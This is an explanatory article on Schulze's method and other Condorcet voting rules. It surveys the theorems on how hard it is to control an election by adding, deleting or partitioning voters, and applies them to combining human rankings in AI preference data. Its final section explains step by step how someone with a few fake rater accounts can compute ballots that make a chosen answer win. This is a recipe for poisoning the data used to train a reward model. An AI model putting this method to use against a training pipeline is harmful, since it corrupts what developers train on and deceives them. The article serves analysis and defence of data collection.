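# Condorcet voting rules, fake raters and deleted votes in AI preference data

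## What are Condorcet rules, and how does Schulze's method choose a winner?

AI companies train their models on human judgements of the models' answers. Several raters may rank the same answers to a question, and they often disagree, so somebody has to combine their rankings into one result. The collector can't be sure that all the rankings are honest, because one person may run ten rater accounts. Whoever keeps the data may also have removed some raters, for good reasons or bad ones.

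Voting theory deals with the same task, with voters in place of raters and candidates in place of answers. Condorcet rules, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, elect any candidate who beats each of the others in head-to-head majority votes. Schulze's method is the most widely used of these rules. Computer scientists have proved that under Schulze's method it is computationally hard to work out which voters to add, delete or regroup so that a chosen candidate wins, and they call such a rule "resistant" to control. How well this resistance protects against fake raters and deleted votes depends on what the theorems assume and on how human judgements reach an AI model.

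### From human judgements to a trained model

Preference data are human comparisons or rankings of model answers. The best-known way to train on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is described in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). A language model first writes several answers to a prompt, and raters say which of two they prefer, or rank a larger group. Developers then train a reward model, usually a neural network, to give each answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters influence the language model indirectly, because each judgement slightly changes the reward model, which then scores many answers that no rater sees. Some newer methods, such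 as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves.

The fitting step assumes that one true scale of quality lies behind all the judgements and that raters depart from it only by random error. If raters in fact want different things, fitting still produces a single scale, so it acts as an unstated voting rule, combining their preferences in what Conitzer and colleagues call a "rather intransparent or flawed" way. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, derives that under idealised conditions DPO favours answers according to their Borda score, which is how often an answer would win against a randomly drawn rival. Borda's rule is not a Condorcet rule. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use voting theory to choose the rule deliberately, and Condorcet rules are among the options.

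### Margins, Condorcet winners and cycles

*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) follows most of the literature in defining an election as a set of candidates and a collection of ballots. Each ballot is one voter's ranking of all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. When this definition is applied to preference data, each prompt is an election, the answers are the candidates, and each rater's ranking is a ballot.

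For two candidates x and y, the margin of x over y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. If 60 of 100 raters rank x above y and the other 40 rank y above x, the margin of x over y is 20 and that of y over x is −20. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every other candidate. There can't be two, since each would have to beat the other, but there may be none.

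Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three candidates. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. Every single ballot is consistent, yet the majority goes round in a circle. This is a majority cycle, and different rules get out of it differently:

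- Borda's rule, with two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C by 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.
- Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs, a Condorcet rule, drops the narrowest victory, A over B, and elects B.

So any of the three answers can be the best one, given the same 23 opinions. Condorcet rules agree whenever a Condorcet winner exists, but they differ in how they handle cycles.

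### Schulze's method

Markus Schulze proposed his method in 1997 to fix an older rule, the Simpson-Kramer MinMax method, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest. Among other faults, critics had found that nominating many near-identical candidates ("clones") could change MinMax's result, and that the rule could elect the same candidate even after every voter reversed their ranking. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, presents the new method as a slight modification without these faults, and cites random simulations in which the two rules agreed almost 99% of the time. Clones are somewhat relevant to AI answers, because a model asked the same question several times tends to give similar answers.

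Schulze's method uses indirect evidence by weighing chains of pairwise wins. If a beats b and b beats c, that is some reason to place a above c, even when c beats a head to head.

1. Compute the margin for every ordered pair of candidates.
2. List the paths from x to y. A path is a chain of candidates that begins with x, ends with y and repeats nobody. Its strength is the smallest margin along the chain, so a path is as strong as its weakest link.
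3. For every ordered pair, find the strongest path and write P(x, y) for its strength. In symbols, P(x, y) is the maximum, over all paths from x to y, of the minimum margin on the path.
4. Compare the two directions. If P(x, y) is greater than P(y, x), then x knocks out y. The winners are the candidates whom nobody knocks out.

Schulze proves that "knocks out" is transitive (if x knocks out y and y knocks out z, then x knocks out z), so there is always at least one winner. The method is a Condorcet rule because a Condorcet winner has a direct path of positive strength to everyone else, and every path back to the Condorcet winner must end with a link of negative margin.

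Menton and Singh (2018), in *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting*, illustrate the method with an election of eight voters over the candidates a, b and c. Three voters rank them a > b > c, three rank them b > c > a, and two rank them c > a > b. Five voters put a above b and three put b above a, so a beats b by 2. Six against two put b above c, a margin of 4. Five against three put c above a, a margin of 2. There is a cycle and no Condorcet winner. With three candidates only two paths run between any pair, the direct one and the detour through the third candidate:

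| From and to | Direct margin | Detour and its weakest link | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | 2 | a, c, b: smaller of −2 and −4 is −4 | 2 |
| b to a | −2 | b, c, a: smaller of 4 and 2 is 2 | 2 |
| b to c | 4 | b, a, c: both links are −2 | 4 |
| c to b | −4 | c, a, b: both links are 2 | 2 |
| a to c | −2 | a, b, c: smaller of 2 and 4 is 2 | 2 |
| c to a | 2 | c, b, a: smaller of −4 and −2 is −4 | 2 |

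The strongest paths between a and b have strength 2 in each direction, and so do those between a and c. The strongest path from b to c has strength 4, while the one from c to b has strength 2, so b eliminates c. No candidate eliminates a or b, so they tie as winners. Although c beats a directly, it doesn't eliminate a, because the path from a through b to c is as strong as c's direct victory.

Whether a has won this election depends on which of two conventions a paper uses. Menton and Singh count a candidate as successful if it is among the winners, so both a and b succeed. Other papers require a unique winner, so no candidate succeeds. The difference matters in small elections, where ties are common, and a theorem proved under one convention does not automatically hold under the other.

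Schulze's definition is slightly more general than the one in the complexity theorems. It lets voters rank candidates equally or leave some out, and it allows measures of a victory's strength other than the margin, such as the number of votes on the winning side. Schulze shows that all reasonable measures give the same result when every ballot is a complete ranking without ties.

Counting the ballots and finding the winner takes little computing for a handful of candidate answers and many thousands of raters. Counting takes time proportional to the number of voters times the square of the number of candidates. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm, a standard method for finding paths in networks, then goes through the candidates one at a time and checks, for every pair, whether a route through that candidate is stronger than the best route so far. This step takes time that grows with the cube of the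 number of candidates.

Ranked pairs resolves cycles by keeping the strongest victories, whereas Schulze's method removes the weakest until the ambiguity is gone, according to the comparison in *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013). Ranked pairs goes through the victories from the largest margin down and accepts each one unless it would close a cycle with those already accepted. In the election of eight, b over c comes first. The other two victories both have a margin of 2, and accepting either one rules out the other, so the winner depends on the tie-break. The winner is a if a over b is considered first, and b if c over a is. A fixed tie-breaking order keeps the rule easy to compute. Without one, deciding whether a candidate wins under some way of breaking the ties is computationally hard, as *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in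 Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues, 2024) notes. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built an open set of preference data, used ranked pairs to merge its raters' rankings.

Schulze's method has spread mostly through software projects and membership organisations. The Debian project, which maintains a version of the Linux operating system, adopted it in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16. The Wikimedia Foundation used it for three board elections between 2008 and 2011, and Kubernetes, a large open-source software project, uses it too. By Schulze's count in October 2026, more than 200 organisations with over four million members use the method, more than use all other Condorcet rules combined. Schulze's list of users also includes one AI system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that people with opposing views might all accept. It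 generates several drafts, uses a model to predict how each participant would rank them, and applies Schulze's method to the predicted rankings to pick one.

### Hardness as protection

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates who can all win, any rule that always yields a single winner and is not a dictatorship will sometimes reward a voter for ranking the candidates insincerely. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that a voter may be unable to exploit this in practice, because calculating which false ballot to cast takes too long.

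They used computational complexity theory to make "too long" precise. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Finding the Schulze winner is in P. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such question is whether deleting at most one ballot can make candidate a the only winner in the election of eight. The answer is yes, because deleting one of the three b > c > a ballots changes the margins to 3 for a over b, 3 for b over c and 1 for c over a, so a knocks out both rivals. That ballot is the proof, and a computer can check it by recounting without it. Finding the right ballots can be much harder in a large election. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten ballots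 out of a thousand, and an attacker with no better method would have to try them one by one.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and none exists unless P equals NP. To prove that an attack on a voting rule is NP-hard, researchers start from a problem already known to be hard, often 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. They then show how to quickly turn any such formula into an election in which the attack succeeds exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way to plan the attack in every case would therefore also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

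A problem can be NP-hard without needing exponential time. Until recently, most computer scientists believed that 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem, does need exponential time. An OpenAI model's proof refuted that belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The refutation does not show that P equals NP, so the hardness results for voting rules still hold as stated. It also has no practical use for an attacker. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size.

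Bartholdi and colleagues found that most familiar rules offer no protection of this kind. For plurality voting, Borda's rule and several others, a simple procedure finds a false ballot that makes the voter's favourite win, whenever one exists. It puts the favourite first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can go there without preventing the favourite from winning. They proved that a tie-breaking version of Copeland's rule, close to one that chess federations used, is an exception. Under that rule, a candidate's score depends partly on the scores of the opponents it has beaten, so moving one name on the ballot can indirectly help a rival. The simple procedure no longer works, and the problem of finding a successful false ballot is NP-complete.

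In 1992 the same three researchers extended the idea from voters to organisers. In manipulation, the attackers choose what to write on their own ballots. In control, every ballot stays as it was and somebody changes who takes part, by adding, deleting or partitioning voters or candidates. (Partitioning means splitting them into groups that hold preliminary rounds.) Researchers now distinguish 44 standard types of control, among them versions that aim to stop a candidate from winning. Three words describe how a rule stands up to any one of them, and Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Using Complexity to Protect Elections*, explain them for general readers:

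- A rule is immune to an attack that can never change the result in the way the attacker wants.
- It is resistant if the attack sometimes works but deciding whether it works in a given election is NP-hard.
- It is vulnerable if the attack sometimes works and an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether it does.

"Resistant" thus means much less here than it does in everyday use. Schulze's method is resistant to control by deleting voters, but deleting one voter was enough to make *a* the outright winner in the election of eight. Any protection comes from the difficulty of finding the right voters to remove. Maushagen and colleagues hope only that this difficulty may deter an attacker from spending resources on the search. They also point out that control need not be malicious. A get-out-the-vote drive adds voters, and a company that removes careless raters from its preference data deletes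 them, which affects the count just as it would if the company meant to change the winner.

The theorems show that the problem is NP-hard even for an attacker who knows every ballot, which is rarely the case in practice. This assumption makes the results stronger. However, Faliszewski and colleagues warn that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no algorithm can solve the problem quickly for every possible election, but the particular thousand ballots an attacker wants to tamper with may not be among the hard cases.

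## What has been proved about adding, deleting and partitioning voters?

Researchers call the person who attempts control the chair. The chair knows every ballot and wants one particular candidate, p, to win. There are three standard ways to interfere with the voters, and each gives a yes-or-no question:

- Adding voters: besides the registered voters there is a fixed pool of other voters, whose ballots the chair also knows. Can p win if the chair admits at most k voters from the pool?
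- Deleting voters: can p win if the chair removes at most k voters?
- Partitioning voters: can the chair split the voters into two groups so that p wins a two-stage election? Each group first votes separately on all the candidates. The winners from the two groups then meet in a final, in which every voter takes part.

*How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1992) defined these problems for a chair with a constructive aim, which is to make candidate p win. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) added the destructive aim, where the chair only wants to stop p from winning, which may be possible even when the chair can't get a favourite elected.

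### The three problems in the election of eight

In the eight-voter election, three voters rank a > b > c, three rank b > c > a and two rank c > a > b. Under Schulze's method, a and b tie for first place.

Deleting one b > c > a voter makes a the sole winner, which also achieves the destructive aim against b. Deleting one a > b > c voter instead makes b the sole winner. No single deletion brings c into first place. Deleting one voter from each of the two larger blocs produces a three-way tie, and c wins alone only after four deletions, two from each of those blocs. The answer to the deletion question therefore depends on p, k and whether a shared victory counts.

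The effect of adding voters depends on who is in the pool. Adding one a > b > c voter makes a the sole winner. If the only voter in the pool ranks c > a > b, the chair can produce a three-way tie but not a sole winner.

Partition can do more for c, without removing any voters. Suppose the first group contains the three a > b > c voters and two of the b > c > a voters, and the second contains the two c > a > b voters and the remaining b > c > a voter. In the first group, a beats both b and c by 3 to 2. In the second, c beats a by 3 to 0 and b by 2 to 1. So a and c go to the final, where all eight voters take part with their ballots unchanged. c wins by 5 to 3, despite being the only candidate who lost the original election, because the first round eliminated b, who beats c by 6 to 2.

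The 1992 paper ignored ties in first-round groups. Later papers use two tie models. Under "ties eliminate", a group with several winners sends nobody to the final, and under "ties promote" it sends all of them. The choice of model can decide the election. Suppose the chair puts the a > b > c and b > c > a voters in one group and the two c > a > b voters in the other. Then a and b tie in the first group and c wins the second. When ties eliminate, c is alone in the final and wins. When ties promote, all three reach the final, which repeats the original election, and c loses.

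Menton and Singh compare partitioning voters to gerrymandering, but real gerrymandering has to respect geography, while the chair in the theorem can put any voter in either group. That freedom is one reason to be careful with the model. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014), in *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, call control "by far the most troubled as to naturalness" of the three main kinds of attack on elections (the others are manipulation and bribery).

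### Which rules are resistant

In *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*, Parkes and Xia proved in 2012 that both rules are resistant to adding and deleting voters, whether the aim is to make a candidate win or to prevent a candidate from winning. In 2013, Menton and Singh proved that Schulze's rule is also resistant to partitioning voters, for both aims and under both tie models.

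The table compares these rules with four others when the aim is to make p win. Copeland's rule, in its usual form, gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head victory and half a point for each tie. The plain Condorcet rule elects the Condorcet winner, or nobody if there is none. Under approval voting, each voter says yes or no to every candidate, and the candidate with the most yeses wins. Under plurality, the candidate with the most first places wins. The Copeland entries come from *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2007), and those for the other three rules come from the 1992 paper and from Hemaspaandra and colleagues.

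| Rule | Adding voters | Deleting voters | Partition, ties eliminate | Partition, ties promote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | resistant | resistant | resistant | resistant |
| Ranked pairs | resistant | resistant | open | open |
| Copeland | resistant | resistant | resistant | resistant |
| Plain Condorcet | resistant | resistant | resistant | resistant |
| Approval | resistant | resistant | resistant | resistant |
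| Plurality | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant |

The two tie models make no difference to the plain Condorcet rule, which never has more than one winner. Maushagen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, most partition problems for ranked pairs were still unsolved.

When the aim is to stop p from winning, the plain Condorcet rule and approval voting become vulnerable to all of these attacks. The entries for Schulze's method and plurality stay the same, as do the entries for adding and deleting voters under ranked pairs. Schulze's method has its clearest advantage over the simpler rules in this case.

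Under plurality, neither adding nor deleting voters to help p requires any real search. The chair adds only voters who put p first, or counts how many supporters each stronger rival has to lose. Under the plain Condorcet rule, one ballot can help p against some rivals and hurt p against others, so to make p win the chair must find a set of ballots that works against every rival at once. Stopping p is much easier, because p loses as soon as one rival ties it head-to-head. The chair can count the ballots needed for each rival separately. Counting rivals separately fails under Schulze's method, because a candidate who loses a head-to-head contest can still beat that opponent through a longer path, as a does against c in the election of eight.

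In their results on Schulze's method, Parkes and Xia require p to be the only winner, but the results also hold when p may share the victory. Menton and Singh prove their partition results only for the convention that allows sharing. The introduction to Parkes and Xia's paper lists destructive control by deleting votes as an open problem for Schulze's method, but a later theorem and the summary table list the method as resistant. Parkes and Xia probably meant deleting candidates in the introduction, since the table marks that problem as open, and Maushagen and colleagues list the voter result as proved.

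### Why adding voters is hard under Schulze's method

Parkes and Xia start from an NP-complete problem called exact cover by 3-sets. It consists of q elements, where q is a multiple of 3, and a list of sets that each contain three of those elements. The question is whether q/3 of the sets together contain every element exactly once.

They turn any such puzzle into an election with one candidate for each element and two more candidates, c and d. The chair wants c to be the sole winner. The registered voters' ballots produce these margins:

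- c beats d by 2q/3 + 2.
- d beats every element by 2q.
- Every element beats c by 4q/3 − 2.

All other margins are zero. Ballots with the right margins are easy to construct by a method that David McGarvey published in 1953. One ballot ranks x first, y second and the others in some order. A second ballot ranks the others in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Together they raise the margin of x over y by 2 and cancel out for every other pair. Repeating this for different pairs gives any set of even margins.

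The pool contains one voter for each set in the puzzle. Each voter ranks their set's three elements first, then c, then d, then the other elements. The chair may add q/3 voters.

Each added voter raises c's margin over d by 1 and ranks three elements above c, so those three each gain 1 on c while all the others lose 1. The strongest path from c to any element runs through d, and its strength is c's margin over d, the weakest link. For c to win alone, that margin must end up larger than every element's margin over c, so the chair must choose voters such that no element gains on c twice.

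For example, with six elements and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}, the chair may add two voters. At first c beats d by 6, d beats every element by 12, and every element beats c by 6. Candidates c and d share the victory.

Suppose the chair adds the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Then c beats d by 8. One new voter raises each element's margin over c by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, so each element still beats c by 6. The paths from c have strength 8 and the paths back have strength 6, so c is the sole winner.

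If the chair adds {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} instead, element 3 gains twice and now beats c by 8. The path from d through element 3 to c has strength 8, equal to c's victory over d, so c and d still share first place. The third possible pair also fails, because elements 4 and 5 each gain twice. Adding only one voter isn't enough either. The chair succeeds only with the two sets that cover every element exactly once.

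With three sets the answer is obvious, but with thousands the chair's problem is as hard as the puzzle. However, the constructed election has q + 2 candidates, so a large puzzle produces an election with very many candidates.

The proof for deleting voters uses the same idea in reverse. The voters who represent sets are already in the election, and each one ranks d first, then the elements outside its set, then c, then the elements in its set. Removing such a voter changes c's margins exactly as adding one did in the earlier proof. Parkes and Xia also rank c fairly high on every ballot that serves only to set up the margins, so that the chair gains nothing by deleting those voters.

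The proof for the destructive case, where the chair's aim is to stop d, lowers c's starting margin over d by 2. Except in the smallest puzzles, d then starts as the sole winner, and the chair can bring c level with d only by finding an exact cover.

### The proof for partitioning voters

Menton and Singh use 3-SAT for partition. Given a formula with n variables, they create two voters for each variable, one who stands for "true" and one who stands for "false". Splitting the voters into groups thus resembles assigning values to the variables. The candidates are p, one candidate for each clause, one for each variable, and an extra candidate a. (A clause is a part of the formula that is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds.)

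If ties eliminate candidates, p must win one of the groups outright. Another n voters set p's starting margins in that group. Among them, p is n votes ahead of each clause candidate, n − 4 behind each variable candidate and n − 2 behind a. A "true" or "false" voter ranks p above a and above every variable candidate except the one for its own variable. It also ranks p above the candidates for clauses that its value satisfies and below the other clause candidates.

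Suppose that exactly one voter from each pair joins p's group. Then p gains n votes on a and n − 2 on each variable candidate, and finishes 2 ahead of all of them. If s of the chosen values satisfy a clause, p finishes 2s ahead of that clause's candidate. So p beats everyone in the group if the chosen values satisfy every clause, but only ties with the candidate of any clause they leave unsatisfied. To make p win the group with such a split, the chair therefore has to find values that satisfy the whole formula.

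The printed argument is incomplete. If the chair leaves out one pair and sends one voter from each of the others, p beats every other candidate in that group by at least one vote, whether or not the formula can be satisfied. The proof must therefore rely on the other group to rule out such splits. For a formula with more than six variables, every clause candidate beats p head to head in the final, so p also needs the other group to send no clause candidate there. Whether that happens depends on how the voters rank the clause candidates relative to one another, which Menton and Singh don't specify. These gaps don't make the theorem false, and later papers accept it, but the partition entries for Schulze's method rest on weaker proofs than those for adding and deleting voters.

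### Attacks on the candidates

Control also covers attacks on the candidates, and Schulze's method does less well against these. There are 11 standard attacks, counting each tie model separately, and each can have a constructive or a destructive aim, which gives 22 problems. (The figure of 44 also counts the two conventions about shared victories separately.) *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton, 2012) reports that 15 of the 22 are NP-hard for Schulze's method, and shows that they become tractable when there are few candidates. The 15 are all 11 constructive attacks and the four destructive attacks on voters.

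The other seven are all attempts to stop p by changing the candidates. Four of them split the candidates into groups for a preliminary round, and Menton and Singh found a simple method for these. The chair finds a candidate who beats p head to head and puts the two in a group together. In the election of eight, c beats a by 5 to 3, so a preliminary round between a and c eliminates a. If no candidate beats or ties with p head to head, no such split can stop p. This would matter for AI preference data if raters compared answers in rounds and somebody else decided which answers were compared first.

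Menton and Singh left open the three remaining problems, which concern adding or deleting candidates to stop p from winning. Maushagen and colleagues have since found a polynomial-time algorithm for deleting candidates when the aim is to keep p from even sharing the victory. The complexity of adding candidates remained open.

Other rules are resistant to more of the 22 attacks than Schulze's method. Fallback voting, which mixes approval with rankings, is resistant to 20, the most of any natural rule when Menton and Singh wrote. But the two attacks it is vulnerable to are adding and deleting voters to stop a candidate from winning, and Schulze's method is resistant to both. A collector who mainly worries about fake or missing raters would therefore learn little from the overall count.

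Ranked pairs also looks stronger than Schulze's method in theory. Parkes and Xia found it resistant to every attack they studied, including destructive attacks on candidates and strategic voting by groups, which are easy to plan under Schulze's method. They concluded that there was good support for adopting ranked pairs in practice.

### Replacing voters, and later corrections

Sometimes the number of voters is fixed, for instance when a project has funding for exactly 200 raters, so a chair who removes one voter must add another. Maushagen and colleagues proved in 2024 that deciding whether the chair can succeed this way is also NP-complete. The result holds for Schulze's method and ranked pairs, for both aims, and whether or not a shared victory counts. As in the proof for adding voters, each voter in the pool stands for a set of three elements, and the chair succeeds only by choosing voters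 whose sets form an exact cover.

The same applies to a chair who must add an exact number of voters and delete an exact number. Combining attacks doesn't make planning them easier in the worst case either. If a chair may add voters, delete voters and bribe some of those who remain, the problem still includes cases where only one of these is allowed, and each is NP-hard by itself.

More recent work has mostly compared the control problems with each other. Chavrimootoo and colleagues looked for pairs of problems that always have the same answer, and in 2026 reported 64 new pairs that do and 1,901 that don't, across seven voting rules. These results don't change any entry in the table, but some show that one entry reveals little about another.

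A constructive problem and a destructive one can never be the same problem under any voting rule. An election with one candidate and no permitted changes shows this. If that candidate wins, the constructive aim succeeds and the destructive one fails, and if the rule elects nobody, the reverse is true. Another result is that, for adding or deleting voters, the two conventions about shared victories coincide only under rules that never elect more than one candidate. Ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaking order is such a rule, but Schulze's method can elect several candidates.

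The power to delete voters also differs from the power to delete candidates. Chavrimootoo and colleagues give an example with three voters, two of whom rank the candidates a > b > c > d while the third ranks them d > a > b > c. A chair can make d win by deleting the first two voters, but not by deleting two candidates, because whichever of a, b and c is left still beats d by 2 votes to 1. The example works under any rule that elects a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

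Some published proofs contained mistakes. Menton and Singh gave a reduction from 3-SAT to prove that deleting candidates to make a chosen candidate p win is NP-hard under Schulze's method. Maushagen and colleagues found a satisfiable formula with two clauses for which the reduction fails. The chair should be able to make p win by deleting two candidates, but no two deletions do so. All victories in the constructed election had the same size, and even after the intended deletions an opponent still had a detour to p as strong as the original path. The corrected version doubles the size of the main victories and gives p a weaker path back to such opponents that is still strong enough to match the detour. Menton and Singh agreed that this repairs the proof.

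In a 2012 preprint, Menton and Singh claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for deleting candidates to stop p from winning. They removed the claim from later versions and called the problem open. Maushagen and colleagues re-established the result twelve years after the preprint. In March 2026, Hemaspaandra and colleagues published a correction to half of one proof in *Anyone but Him*, more than twenty years after the paper first appeared. Both theorems whose proofs were corrected still hold.

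## Do the hardness results cover one person with many rater accounts?

The hardness results don't cover this case, because a person who opens ten rater accounts decides what all ten ballots contain. That problem is easy under Schulze's method. The theorem on adding voters concerns a different problem. In Parkes and Xia's definition of that problem, the extra ballots are fixed in advance and the chair only decides which of them to count. They nevertheless call control by adding votes equivalent to false-name manipulation, in which one person votes under several names.

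### Choosing ballots and writing them

Suppose somebody wants c to win the eight-voter election, where a and b share first place. If every voter in the pool ranks a > b > c, adding voters cannot elect c. Each new voter increases b's margin over c, which is already the largest in the election, so b still eliminates c.

The owner of fake accounts can submit c > a > b instead. One such ballot produces only a three-way tie. With two, c beats a by 4, a beats b by 4, and b beats c by only 2. The path from c through a to b has strength 4, while the strongest path from b to c has strength 2, so c is the sole winner.

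Two of the eight voters sincerely rank the candidates c > a > b. Either of them could open two more accounts, submit that ranking from all three, and get c elected. Every ballot would be sincere, so a collector who checked only for sincerity would find nothing wrong.

An attacker who writes the ballots can also easily manipulate the elections in the hardness proof. In the proof for adding voters, every ballot in the pool ranks three elements above c. An attacker with fake accounts can rank c first, d second and the elements last. In the example with six elements, c beats d by 6 and every element beats c by 6. One such ballot changes those margins to 7 and 5 and makes c the sole winner. For a puzzle with q elements, the attacker needs q/3 − 1 of these ballots, one fewer than the chair may add, and doesn't have to solve the puzzle.

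In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon distinguish control from attacks by sybils, which are fake or duplicate identities. In control, an outsider changes the structure of the election, for example by adding or removing votes. In a sybil attack, the outsider can't change the structure but controls how some of the voters vote. They still consider the two formally similar, because a sybil attack resembles control in which the outsider may add voters up to a certain fraction of the electorate. The comparison accounts for the number of extra ballots but not for who chooses their content.

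The fake-account attack is the special case of control by adding voters in which the chair's pool contains plenty of copies of every possible ranking. It can therefore be easy even though the general problem is NP-hard. In Parkes and Xia's proof, the pool in the hard cases contains no ballot that helps c against every other candidate.

### Planning the attack under Schulze's method

Voting theorists call the attacker's problem coalitional manipulation. The problem is to determine whether, given the honest ballots, a group of manipulators can fill in a certain number of additional ballots so that their candidate wins. The mathematics is the same whether the additional ballots belong to several people who have agreed on a plan or to one person with several accounts, although one person can coordinate them more easily.

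Parkes and Xia used a result of Schulze's to solve the case of a single manipulator. If a candidate shares first place, one suitable extra ballot makes that candidate the sole winner. No single ballot can do this for a candidate who isn't already among the winners, so a manipulator only has to check whether the favourite is one of them.

They also showed why this check isn't enough for two manipulators, using an election with candidates a, b, c and d. Candidates a and c each beat b by 10, d beats c by 8, b beats d by 6, and c beats a by 4, while a and d tie. The winner is a. Two manipulators who want c to win alone can make c knock out a or d, but not both. To knock out d, they must both rank b above d, which strengthens c's path through b to d. To knock out a, they must both rank d above b, which weakens a's path to c. If they checked one rival at a time, they would wrongly conclude that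 the attack works.

In 2013, Gaspers and colleagues solved the problem for any number of manipulators with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when all ballots count equally. It lowers certain limits on path strengths by 2 at a time, so it can take very long when some voters have enormous weights. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (Müller and Kosub, 2018) presents an algorithm that avoids this delay by lowering each limit to its new value in one step. The result therefore also covers collectors who give some raters more weight than others, whatever the number of candidates.

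The algorithm needs only W, the total weight of the fake ballots, and the margins between the candidates. If every account counts once, W is the number of fake accounts. To make c the sole winner, the attacker has to give c a stronger path to each rival x than x has back to c. For each rival x, the algorithm computes an upper bound U(x). In any successful attack, the strongest path from x back to c is weaker than U(x).

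1. Set every ceiling to the largest margin in the election plus W. No path can be stronger than that after the attack.
2. Lower the ceilings by looking at c's paths to each rival. In the best case for c, all the fake ballots support every link of such a path, which adds W to each margin. A path is also limited by the ceiling of every rival on it. (If c reaches x through y, then y can reach c through x, so x can't have a strong path back to c without giving one to y.) If the strongest path from c to x under these limits is weaker than U(x), lower U(x) to its strength.
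3. Lower the ceilings by looking at the rivals' victories over each other. Suppose y has a lower ceiling than x and beats x by so much that, even if every fake ballot ranks x above y, the remaining margin is at least U(y). Then y can always go through x to reach c, so a strong path from x to c would break y's ceiling. Lower U(x) to U(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no ceiling changes.
5. For each rival x, subtract W from x's margin over c, because every fake ballot will rank c first. If the result is below U(x) for every rival, the attack can succeed. Otherwise it can't.

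In the election with four candidates, the ceilings develop as follows when the attacker has two or three accounts:

| | Two accounts: U(a), U(b), U(d) | Three accounts: U(a), U(b), U(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12, 12, 12 | 13, 13, 13 |
| After c's paths to the rivals | 6, 12, 8 | 7, 13, 9 |
| After a's victory over b | 6, 6, 8 | 7, 7, 9 |
| After c's paths again | 6, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Each ceiling must exceed | −6, −12, 6 | −7, −13, 5 |

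With two accounts, the attack fails because d's ceiling is 6 and would need to be higher than 6. This agrees with Parkes and Xia's finding. With three accounts, all the conditions hold.

To construct the attacker's ballot, Müller and Kosub draw an arrow from candidate y to candidate z if y's margin over z plus W is at least U(z) and y's ceiling is no lower than z's. They prove that c can reach every other candidate along these arrows, and choose one route to each. The ballot lists the candidates from the highest ceiling to the lowest, with c first, and breaks ties so that every chosen route runs down the ballot. Here the routes are c to a, c to b, and c through b to d, so the attacker can submit c > a > b > d from all three accounts. Afterwards c has paths of strength 7 to a, 13 to b and 9 to d, and a, b and d each have a path of strength 5 back to c.

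The same procedure finds the two copies of c > a > b in the election of eight. Both ceilings come down to 4. The two ballots reduce b's margin over c, the critical figure, from 4 to 2, so the attack succeeds. With one account, the ceilings are 3 and b still beats c by 3, which allows only a shared victory. Müller and Kosub solve the version with shared victories by allowing equality in the final test and changing one inequality in step 3.

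Once the margins are counted, computing the ceilings takes time proportional to at most the fifth power of the number of candidates, and Müller's bachelor's thesis contains a version that needs only the cube. With ten answers as candidates, the fifth power is 100,000, which a laptop can handle easily. The number of honest raters doesn't affect the running time of this step.

Stopping a candidate is simpler still. Parkes and Xia proved that M manipulators can end a candidate's sole victory exactly when some rival's strongest path to that candidate is at most 2M weaker than the candidate's strongest path to the rival. In the four-candidate election, the strongest path from a to c has strength 6, and the strongest path back has strength 4. The gap is 2, so one account can deprive a of sole victory, for example with the ballot c > d > b > a. Yet the corresponding control problem, in which the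 chair picks from a pool of voters to stop a candidate, is NP-hard under the same rule.

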